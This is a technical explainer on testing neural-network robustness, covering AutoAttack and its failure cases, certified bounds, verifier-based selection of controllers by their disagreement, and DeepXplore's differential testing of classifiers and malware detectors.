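On the level-set network, PGD with the cross-entropy loss barely lowers accuracy. Croce and Hein found that almost every component of the loss gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective. On the k-winners-take-all network, which sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, FAB fails completely and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does best. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is still two percentage points lower than under Square Attack alone, because the gradient-based attacks succeed on some images where Square Attack fails.

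On the PGD-trained network, by contrast, the three gradient attacks give results within one percentage point of each other. The combined figure of 44.04% is almost the same as the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with a separate search for each wrong class. Such close results from different methods don't prove that the figure is right, but they make a much lower true figure less likely.

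### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

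They also tested nine networks with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. All nine had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points.

Several of the defences presented as the most robust to date turned out to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. Robustness had improved, but more slowly than the literature suggested, and most of the improvement came from adversarial training with extra data.

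### How to test a classifier

A sound test goes roughly in this order.

1. **Fix the threat model.** State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. For a randomised defence, the attacker normally knows the distribution of the random choices but not their values. Athalye and colleagues advise against limiting the attacker's computing time. If attacks on one model take ten seconds instead of one but succeed equally often, the model isn't more robust.
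2. **Run several strong attacks and count image by image.** PGD alone still flatters some models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists results for four robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. One had 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while the gap for the most robust of the four was only 1.6 points.
3. **Check that the attacks have converged.** Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and raise the budget until it reaches zero. A plateau isn't enough by itself. Croce and Hein saw PGD level off at every step size they tried, at a lower loss than Auto-PGD went on to reach.
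4. **Try attacks that don't use the model's gradients.** These include Square Attack, adversarial examples from another network, and random sampling within the budget.
5. **Design an attack for this particular defence.** If the defence then changes, design a new one.

AutoAttack covers the second step and part of the fourth. It also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning after seeing the k-winners-take-all result. They then gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, and the network's accuracy dropped from 18.5% to 7.4%.

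The fifth step is the hardest. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of attack can't be automated. Following a checklist isn't enough either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes one but warns that a useless defence could pass every item, and that PGD training, one of the strongest defences then known, didn't pass them all.

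### Dummy classes

A recent family of defences causes AutoAttack to overestimate their robustness without masking any gradients. For a task with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, one for each real class and one for its dummy partner. Training pushes the network to classify adversarial examples of a cat as "dummy cat", which the system then reports as "cat".

Suppose an attack leaves the logits at 1.5 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. The usual objective compares the correct class with its strongest rival, so the attack appears to succeed by a margin of 3.5. But the system still answers "cat", because it counts dummy cat as cat. To change the answer, the dog logit would have to exceed both cat logits, and it is 2 below the higher one. The easiest way to satisfy the usual objective is to raise the dummy cat logit, which doesn't change the answer.

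Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the objective to push down both outputs at once, with weights that adapt during the search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the measured robustness of a leading defence of this kind fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under their attack. For a network that combined dummy classes with PGD training, measured robustness was 56.8% under AutoAttack, 35.6% under their attack with 100 steps, and 26.4% with 1,000 steps that included targeted searches.

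The fault here is a mismatch between the objective and the oracle. The gradients were accurate, but they were gradients of a quantity that no longer determined the answer. Random search with the same objective wouldn't help, so a gradient-free check can miss the problem too.

### Diffusion-based purification

Purification defences use a generative model to clean each input before classification. The designers of PixelDefend, an early example, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought nobody could differentiate through the whole procedure, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%. Current methods mostly use diffusion models, which remove noise from an image over many steps.

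AutoAttack's standard version is unreliable against these defences because their cleaning is random and uses a long chain of network evaluations, through which computing exact gradients takes a lot of computation. Some versions, including the one that Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose in *AMRM-Pure*, also optimise the input during classification. They tested it with adaptive attacks, as its design requires. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists an attack by Kassis and colleagues designed for diffusion-based purification and rates it fully reproducible.

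Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. If a purified image gets the wrong label in 70% of runs, independently each time, the attack has a 70% chance of succeeding in a single run but less than a 3% chance of succeeding in ten runs out of ten. Two papers that define success differently could therefore report very different robustness for the same defence, even if both report their results accurately.

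RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying. Croce and colleagues say that no standard test of such defences is reliable yet, but they don't claim that the defences can't work.

### Small additions to robust networks

Even some models that RobustBench accepts are less robust than AutoAttack indicates. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result beside the lowest accuracy that anyone has found, and for some entries the second figure is lower. One such entry takes an already robust network and adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their mean. Another adds a block based on differential equations. The table compares these networks with the ones they were built on, using the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and the RobustBench list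 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Addition | Data | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

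In all four cases, AutoAttack shows an improvement, but under an adapted attack the modified network has slightly lower robust accuracy than the original. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the differential-equation block, adding adversarial examples computed on the original network was enough. The gains disappear under the adapted attacks, though the small deficits may not be real, because all these figures are upper bounds.

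### The best results so far

The highest known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench standings of April 2026 was 73.71%, for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images achieved this score, and it classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list.

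In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports a top robust accuracy on ImageNet of 62.12% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with 78.80% accuracy on clean images. The model is a large transformer with MeanSparse added, and the 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone. Adapted attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse networks on the CIFAR datasets by two to three points, so the ImageNet figure is probably somewhat too high. It also isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 record, because the budget is half as large and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

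These records are old for this field. As of July 2026, Bunzel found no model on RobustBench more recent than 2024. Bunzel's own comparison ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, so the MeanSparse network still ranks first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. Robust networks also still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture, by an average of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

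AutoAttack does not show how far its estimate of robust accuracy is above the true value. Scionis and colleagues compared it with their combinations of minimum-distance attacks on 13 defences, judging each attack over the whole range of perturbation budgets. Their L2 combination used 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, against up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, and did at least as well on 12 of the 13 defences. Under L-infinity, their combinations did at least as well on up to 10. These results make a second suite worth running, but its estimate can also be too high, because an attack outside the suite might succeed where it fails.

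### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label a model gives an image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks can only bound from above. No future attack within the budget can reduce the model's accuracy below that share.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between the proven lower bound and its accuracy under attack. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so only 0.4% of the test images remain undecided. For an MNIST network at 0.3, Croce and Hein report a proven 93.32% and 93.96% under attack. AutoAttack's estimate must therefore have been within 0.64 percentage points of the true value on both networks.

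Such narrow gaps come from training a network specifically so that proofs succeed, and on CIFAR-10 this training greatly reduces accuracy. The certified network classifies just 44.73% of clean images correctly, less than half the leader's accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that certificates for networks trained in other ways often fall far short of the true robustness, so a missing certificate, like a failed attack, doesn't settle whether a network is robust.

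So does a failed search for disagreement, since proving that two models agree takes exact verification of both together.

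## Gradient search for disagreement between trained controllers

An adversarial attack on a classifier needs a correct label, but many trained networks do tasks that have none. A network that balances a pole or sets the sending rate of an internet connection takes a series of actions, and only the total reward at the end of a run shows how well it chose them. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues instead compared several networks they had trained for the same task. They looked for the input on which each pair's outputs differed most, then discarded the networks that disagreed most with the rest. They expected the remaining networks to cope best with conditions outside their training.

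They searched in two ways, with an exact verifier and with gradient attacks adapted from FGSM and PGD. The verifier finds the largest disagreement to within a known precision, so comparing the two shows how often gradient search misses it. An extended version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), adds a fourth task and further comparisons.

### A sign step for two models

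For two networks with one output each, the objective is the gap between the outputs:

L(x) = |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

As before, the attack subtracts the gradient of N₂ from the gradient of N₁ and reverses the signs where N₂ has the larger output. It then takes an FGSM step along the resulting gradient.

Two linear models with weights (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, −1) output 6 and 2 on the input (1, 1, 1). The gradient of the gap between their outputs is the difference between the weights, (1, −1, 4), so with ε = 0.1 the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The table compares this step with the one that raises the first model's output fastest.

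| Step | N₁ | N₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Sign of the weight difference: (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Sign of the first model's weights: (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The two steps differ only in the second input. Raising this input increases the first model's output, but it increases the second model's output twice as fast, so the gap between the outputs shrinks. An attack on one model can therefore produce disagreement, but only as a by-product.

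Unlike a squared difference, the absolute difference keeps its slope as the gap between the outputs shrinks, so it lacks a useful gradient only where the outputs are equal. However, the search widens the gap in favor of whichever model has the larger output at the start. If N₁'s output is slightly larger there but N₂'s is larger by much more elsewhere, the search may find the smaller disagreement. Running the search once to maximize N₁ − N₂ and once to maximize N₂ − N₁ would avoid this.

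The feasible set also differs from that of an image attack because the inputs are physical quantities, such as speed or delay, and the search may use any value within each input's stated range. In the published formulation, the search starts from the midpoint of every range. The iterated version repeats the step and clips each input to its range, as PGD does.

### Measuring disagreement over a whole domain

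Amir and colleagues call the largest gap between two networks their pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT):

PDT(N₁, N₂) = the smallest α for which |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α at every x in Ψ

Here Ψ is the input domain, the set of all allowed inputs. If each input of the two linear models can range from 0.9 to 1.1, their threshold is 4.6. The sign step finds this threshold exactly because the gap is linear throughout the domain.

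For real networks, they computed the threshold with Marabou, a verifier for networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts. They joined the two networks into one about twice the size, with shared inputs and both outputs, and used Marabou to check whether any input in the domain gives a gap of at least α. Marabou either returns such an input or proves that none exists.

A binary search narrows down the threshold. Suppose the user knows that the gap between the two linear models can't exceed 8. The user first queries a gap of 4, and the answer is yes. The next answers are no for 6, no for 5, and yes for 4.5, so the threshold must lie between 4.5 and 5. Amir and colleagues worked to a precision of 0.5 or 1, depending on the controller.

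Every "yes" comes with a disagreement input, which anyone can check by running both networks. A gradient search can also find such inputs, but it cannot prove a "no", so the largest gap it finds is only a lower bound on the threshold.

A network's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with all the other networks in the set:

DS(Nᵢ) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

where k is the number of networks. The procedure removes the networks with the highest scores, recomputes the scores for those that are left, and repeats until the scores are nearly equal. Amir and colleagues tried three rules for deciding how many networks to remove at a time:

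- **Percentile:** remove the 25% with the highest scores.
- **Max:** sort the scores, find the largest drop between neighbours, and remove every network above it. With scores of 12, 11, 5 and 4, this removes the first two.
- **Combined:** apply whichever of the two rules removes more networks.

### Three controllers in unfamiliar conditions

For each task, the researchers trained networks of the same design that differed only in their random seed, and kept 16 that performed well under the training conditions. They ran the selection on a new input domain. Separately, they simulated all 16 networks under new conditions to see which still performed well.

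In Cartpole, the network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and its output sets the acceleration. During training, the platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4. The new domain covered positions from −10 to −2.4 and from 2.4 to 10, and the cart started near the middle of one of these shifted platforms. A controller that had learned to always steer back towards position 0 would run off the edge.

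**Mountain Car.** The network drives a car out of a valley to a flag on a hill, given only the car's position and speed. In training, the car started at rest on the left, and the flag was at 0.45. In the new conditions, the car started on the right, rolling fast to the left, and the flag was at 0.9.

**Aurora** is a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over an internet link. Its 30 inputs are three statistics about delays and lost packets for each of the last ten time steps. In training, each run began with a sending rate of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, runs began at 2 to 8 times capacity, on a link that could store few waiting packets. Amir and colleagues tested one set of 16 networks trained on runs of 50 steps and another trained on runs of 400.

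The table shows which numbered networks survived when the verifier supplied the thresholds.

| Task | Coped | Failed | Kept by the percentile rule | Kept by the max rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 11 | 6, 7, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 4 | 8, 10, 15 | 2, 4, 15 |
| Aurora, short training | 7 | 9 | 7, 9, 16 | 7, 16 |
| Aurora, long training | 11 | 5 | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 |

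Every surviving network performed well, and the combined rule always gave the same result as one of the other two. But the rules also removed many good networks, including nine of the twelve on Mountain Car under either rule. In the Aurora set with short training, the first four networks removed were the four that did worst in the simulations, and the best one survived.

Ordinary testing would have led to different choices. Among the Aurora networks with short training, number 16 received less reward than number 15 under the training conditions but more under the new ones.

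Cartpole gives the best evidence that the selection works, because three networks picked at random would all be good under 2% of the time. The chance is 6% for Aurora with short training, 29% for Aurora with long training, and 39% for Mountain Car, because most of the Mountain Car networks were good to begin with.

### Searching when the outputs are constrained

For Aurora, Amir and colleagues measured the distance between two networks as the difference between their outputs. They used a more complicated distance for Cartpole and Mountain Car, where the sign of the output gives the direction of the push. They found the largest difference among inputs on which neither output is negative and the largest among inputs on which neither is positive, then took the smaller of the two.

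They explained that good and bad controllers may differ in the direction of their actions as well as the strength. But the distance measures only how much the networks differ in strength when they push the same way. An input on which one network pushes left and the other pushes right counts towards neither maximum, although this is the clearest form of disagreement.

It also makes the gradient search harder, because the constraint now applies to the outputs. Clipping can keep an input within its range, but no simple operation moves an input to the nearest point where both outputs are negative. The search therefore subtracts a penalty for each violation:

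|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| − λ₁ · max(0, N₁(x)) − λ₂ · max(0, N₂(x))

This version applies when outputs must not be positive. The Lagrange multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each output's violation is penalized. Suppose the outputs N₁ and N₂ are 2 and −3. The gap is 5, and a search without penalties would increase N₁ further. Raising N₁ by 1 adds 1 to the gap but adds λ₁ to the penalty, so the search lowers N₁ only if λ₁ is greater than 1. Once both outputs are negative, the penalties are zero.

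The attack alternates between two steps. It first holds the input fixed and adjusts the multipliers to lower the objective, which increases the penalty for any current violation. Then it holds the multipliers fixed and runs PGD on the input to raise the objective.

The published pseudocode may weaken this attack by resetting the multipliers to zero each round. With plain gradient steps, they then grow in proportion to the current violation, so a small violation can leave λ₁ below 1, which is too low to make the search correct it. Carrying the multipliers over from round to round would let the penalty on a persistent violation keep rising.

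### How gradient search compared with the verifier

Sixteen networks form 120 pairs. Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with gradient attacks and compared the resulting thresholds. On Aurora, they used the iterated attack only for the briefly trained networks, because selection with the single-step attack had already succeeded on the others.

| Attack | Task | Same as verifier | Lower | No valid result |
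|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | Aurora, short training | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| One sign step | Aurora, long training | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| PGD | Aurora, short training | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| PGD with multipliers | Mountain Car | 38 | 35 | 47 |
| PGD with multipliers | Cartpole | 56 | 61 | 3 |

In the last column, the attack failed to find outputs of both signs, so it couldn't compute both maxima the distance requires.

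Gradient search did well on Aurora, where a single step matched the verifier on 92.5% of the pairs with long training and PGD matched it on 87% of those with short training. The constrained attack matched the verifier on under half of the Cartpole pairs and under a third of the Mountain Car pairs.

A threshold that is too low makes two networks look more alike than they are, so a bad network may be kept. The next table shows whether selection with the attack's thresholds kept only good networks.

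| Attack and task | Percentile | Max | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Aurora, short training | Yes | No | Yes |
| One step, Aurora, long training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PGD, Aurora, short training | Yes | No | Yes |
| PGD with multipliers, Mountain Car | No | No | No |
| PGD with multipliers, Cartpole | No | No | No |

The 2023 paper concluded that in most cases the gradient-based version selected networks that generalise poorly. Eight of the fifteen runs did keep a bad network, but six of those eight used the constrained attack. When the objective was a plain gap, seven of nine runs kept only good networks.

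More accurate thresholds didn't always improve the selection. On Aurora with short training, PGD matched the verifier on 34 more pairs than the single step did, yet the same two rules succeeded and the same one failed. Selection depends on the order of the scores, so errors that don't change the order don't affect it. The max rule may be more sensitive to errors because it relies on finding one large drop between neighbouring scores.

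Amir and colleagues also tried random sampling, running 1,000 random inputs from the new domain through every pair of networks and using the largest gap they saw. The method kept bad networks in some of the Mountain Car runs and some of the Aurora runs with short training. But on Cartpole it kept only good networks under all three rules, while the constrained gradient attack kept bad ones under all three.

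Random sampling had the advantage of needing no gradient or multipliers, but a well-configured gradient search should still beat it on a problem with four inputs. Its failure to do so is a warning sign about the attack, as it would be in tests of classifiers. The evidence is less direct here, because sampling could have found smaller gaps and still ranked the networks correctly. Still, the Cartpole result seems to reflect this particular attack more than gradient search in general. Random restarts might have helped.

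Mountain Car looks harder for any method that doesn't rely on proof. In over a third of its pairs, none of the 1,000 random inputs gave a negative output. The inputs on which both networks give negative outputs must therefore fill a small part of the domain, and a search from the midpoint may find no gradient that leads there. The verifier, however, can impose the sign condition directly.

### Do good controllers agree?

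The selection rests on what Amir and colleagues call the Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's remark in *Anna Karenina* that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They argue that correct answers should be similar, though there may be endless ways to get an answer wrong. Independently trained networks that agree on an unfamiliar input are therefore probably right.

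As a test, they compared the average thresholds of the good and bad networks among those the selection had discarded.

| Task | Pairs of good networks | Pairs of bad networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4.0 | 8.44 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Aurora, short training | 20.67 | 26.22 |
| Aurora, long training | 9.32 | 25.3 |
| Arithmetic | 180 | 299 |

The good networks agreed more in every case. The comparison probably understates the difference because it leaves out the surviving networks, which were all good and agreed with each other most. But the good networks disagreed a great deal too, and on Aurora with short training their average threshold was only about a fifth lower than the bad networks'.

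The arithmetic task comes from the 2024 version. Its networks learned to add the first two of ten numbers between −10 and 10, and were then tested on numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The selection removed all the bad networks here too. However, Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and put only the five best and the five worst into the pool, which made the two groups easier to separate than they would be in practice.

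The hypothesis is most likely to fail when bad networks share errors. Suppose a pool of 16 contains five good networks whose outputs stay within 1 of each other, and eleven bad ones that each differ by 10 from every other network. A good network's disagreement score is (4 × 1 + 11 × 10)/15 = 7.6, and a bad one's is 10. The procedure removes the bad networks first, even though they are the majority. But suppose six of the bad networks make the same mistake and stay within 1 of each other. Their score falls to (5 × 1 + 10 × 10)/15 = 7.0, which is lower than the good networks' score. After the procedure removes the other five bad networks, the good networks score 6.4 and the six bad ones score 5.5, so it starts removing the good ones.

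The procedure therefore favours the largest group of networks that agree, whether or not they are right. It worked on Cartpole because too few of the eleven bad networks agreed closely enough with one another. On other tasks, bad networks may well share errors, because networks with the same design, training data and training method have much in common. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even two different kinds of digit classifier usually chose the same wrong class when an attack fooled both. Controllers could also agree closely and all fail because of a simple shared fault, such as pushing at full strength in one direction whenever the position is outside the range they trained on.

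Amir and colleagues partly tested the effect of a bad majority. Most of their Mountain Car networks were good, so they repeated the selection on smaller pools. Each pool contained all four bad networks and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 good ones, and they tried every possible choice of good networks. The table shows the chance that a network picked at random from the pool is good, before and after selection.

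| Good and bad networks in the pool | Before selection | After, percentile rule | After, max rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 and 4 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 and 4 | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Selection improved the odds in every kind of pool, but it was unreliable when few networks were good. With two good networks and four bad ones, the max rule kept at least one bad network in 35 of the 66 pools. A user who doesn't know how many networks are good can't tell which row applies.

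When a task has more than one good solution, two controllers may both succeed with different strategies, and the procedure will treat their differences as a fault. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that agreement doesn't guarantee that the selected networks are correct.

The threshold also depends on the chosen domain, because it is a worst case over every combination of values within the stated ranges, including combinations that may never occur in operation. One such input can make two otherwise similar controllers look very different. The benefit is that the threshold doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. When Amir and colleagues changed the distribution of the Aurora test conditions without changing the ranges, the networks that the selection had removed still did badly.

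Comparing outputs on random samples was less reliable. For Cartpole, the researchers examined all 560 groups of three networks and picked the group whose outputs varied least over 10,000 random inputs from the new domain. That group contained a bad network that the verifier-based selection had removed.

### The cost of a proof

All these networks are tiny. The Cartpole and Aurora controllers have two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the Mountain Car controllers have two of 64 and 16. A joined pair of Cartpole networks has 96 ReLUs, so there are up to 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of on/off states. The verifier can skip most of these, but the work was still considerable, with 48,000 queries for Cartpole, 24,000 for Aurora and 10,080 for Mountain Car. Each Mountain Car query finished within an hour on a single processor, but 12 of the Aurora queries hadn't finished after 12 hours.

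The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 120 for 16 networks to 4,950 for 100. For larger networks, the difficulty of each query matters more. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question of whether two networks' outputs ever differ by more than a stated amount. This is NP-hard for ReLU networks, as is computing exact robust accuracy. The paper also proves that deciding whether two classifiers ever choose different classes is equally hard.

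Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer instead of bounding each network separately. If two outputs can each lie anywhere between 0 and 10, separate bounds allow a gap of 10, even if the outputs never differ by more than 0.5 on the same input. On handwritten-digit networks and pruned copies of them, VeryDiff proved agreement in 352 cases. α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved it in 175, and Marabou in 10. VeryDiff's advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, which controllers trained from different random seeds usually don't have, so the advantage would probably be smaller for them.

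α,β-CROWN was better at finding disagreements on the same networks, with 110 against VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the adversarial attacks built into α,β-CROWN explain this. Gradient search can be a useful part of a verifier, then, even though it proves nothing by itself.

Gradient search isn't always the best way to find bad inputs. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaced PGD with a more exact optimisation method inside a verifier for single networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method came much closer than PGD to the true worst case.

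Gradient search could also shorten the binary search that Amir and colleagues used. If an attack has found a gap of 20, the verifier can skip every smaller value and start by checking whether any input gives a gap of 21. If none does, the threshold is known to within 1. For the 104 Aurora pairs on which PGD matched the verifier, one proof per pair should have been enough.

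## DeepXplore and differential testing of networks

Amir and colleagues used disagreement to choose between networks. Software testers were already using it to find bugs. In differential testing, they run several programs written for the same job on the same input and investigate every case where the outputs differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to neural networks and used gradients to search for the differences. It found thousands of them in 15 networks. It also introduced neuron coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, which has held up much less well than the search method.

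### Comparing programs

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used differential testing on C compilers, which translate source code into executable programs. A generator produced random C programs, too many and too ugly for anyone to work out what each should print, so McKeeman's team ran each one through several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed, the program was a candidate for a bug report. Another tool then shortened the program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, which often took 10,000 or more compilations.

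Two different results can both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. The team reran each suspect program with checks for illegal operations, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, and discarded the program if a check failed.

Differential testing works well on compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) that three years of random testing found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and that every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of a program.

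Few random programs expose a difference between the compilers, so McKeeman relied on running millions of them. Unlike a compiler, a neural network has a gradient with respect to its input, and Pei and colleagues used it to steer each test towards an input on which the networks disagree.

### The search

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, white-box access to all of them, and unlabelled seed inputs.

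1. Take a seed x to which all the networks give the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random.
3. Pick a neuron n that no saved test has activated so far.
4. Compute the input gradient of the objective below.
5. Alter the gradient so that the next step will stay inside the feasible set.
6. Add the altered gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the input.
7. If network j now gives a different class from the others, save the input and move on to the next seed. If not, return to step 3.

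The run ends when the saved inputs have activated a chosen share of the neurons. The objective, which the search raises, is

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term holds up the other networks' confidence in the shared class, the second lowers network j's confidence, and the third tries to activate the neuron.

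Suppose three networks classify a picture as a car or a face. On the seed, network j gives "car" a probability of 0.95, and the others give it 0.90 and 0.85. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.95 = 0.80. A few steps later, the probabilities are 0.40 for network j and 0.80 and 0.75 for the others. The objective has risen to 1.15, and network j now classifies the picture as a face.

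This objective has a usable gradient even where the networks agree, so the search needs no random start. But it uses probabilities, which barely change with the input when a network is very confident. Using logits instead might well improve the search, since they worked much better than probabilities in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is almost useless for a network, because the code performs the same short list of operations on every input. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single input was enough to run all the code.

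They proposed neuron coverage instead: the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates, where "activates" means that the neuron's output exceeds a threshold t. If one picture activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activates two of the remaining three, coverage rises to 87.5%. (The formula printed in the paper requires every input to activate a neuron, but the experiments count a neuron if one input does. Under the printed version, adding tests could only lower coverage.)

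Ten randomly chosen test inputs covered at most 33.1% of any network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75, with each layer's outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1. They covered 0.3% of the neurons in one photograph classifier.

Pei and colleagues added coverage to the objective because a search for differences alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different inputs. They argued that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, so tests that activate more neurons should exercise more of what the network has learned. As evidence, they compared pairs of digits on a network with 268 neurons, of which each digit activated about 84. On average, two examples of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons, and two different digits shared 46.

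### What the search may change

Pei and colleagues wanted changes that were larger than those an adversarial attack makes and that could occur in the real world, so their constraints limit the type of change but not its norm.

- **Lighting.** Every pixel rises or falls by the same amount. The search averages the gradient over all pixels and brightens the image if the average is positive, or darkens it if not.
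- **One rectangle.** The search changes only the pixels inside a small rectangle, which it may place anywhere. This imitates an object that blocks part of a camera's view.
- **Specks of dirt.** The search picks several tiny squares and may only darken them.
- **Android apps.** The malware detectors read 545,333 yes-or-no features of an app. The search may add entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, but may not remove any or touch the code, so the app should keep working.
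- **PDF files.** The detectors read 135 measurements of a file, such as the number of fonts. The search changes these by whole numbers, within limits for each one taken from earlier work on evading such detectors.

DeepXplore changes the gradient before each step, whereas PGD corrects the input afterward. If the gradient for four pixels is (0.5, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2), its average is 0.1, so the lighting rule brightens all four, including the two with negative derivatives.

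These sets allow larger changes than a usual norm budget but contain far fewer images. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 50/255 gives an L-infinity change six times the usual budget of 8/255 and an L2 change of about 10.9, against a usual budget of 0.5, yet the picture remains easy to recognise. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one image, while the lighting rule allows about 500, since a stored pixel has only 256 levels. A tester could try all of these and would then know whether the models disagree on any of them. Some of the same researchers later checked exhaustively in this way for transformations with few enough possible results, as a later version of *DeepXplore* reports.

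That version also acknowledges that the list of transformations is short. Some effects, such as rain and snow, are hard to express as a function with a gradient.

### Results on 15 networks

For each of five datasets, Pei and colleagues tested three networks of different designs, using 2,000 seeds. In every experiment counted here, the image searches could change only the lighting. The times were measured on a laptop and are for the best of five step sizes.

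| Data | Networks | Differences found per network | Time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Three small convolutional networks | 827 to 1,968 | 0.19 s |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 s |
| Road images | Three versions of Nvidia's steering network | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| PDF files | Three malware detectors | 789 to 1,253 | 0.16 s |
| Android apps | Three malware detectors | 2,000 | 7.65 s |

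In the best-known example, a steering network correctly turns left on one road image but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. One malicious PDF was classified as harmless after the search raised, among other things, its size measurement from 1 to 34 and its count of actions from 0 to 21.

The researchers report an overall average of less than a second per difference. The Android detectors were slower, at least for the first difference. The first was usually the hardest to find, because small changes to it then produce many more, so the totals in the table are a poor measure of how many separate faults the networks have.

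The search slows down when the networks are alike. Pei and colleagues tested this by comparing a small digit network with altered copies of itself, allowing up to 1,000 steps per search. When the copy had one extra filter per layer, the search took 70 steps on average to find an input on which the two disagreed. It took 257 steps when their training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, the search found no such input within the limit. Another attack is designed specifically for compressed copies of a network, which also closely resemble the original.

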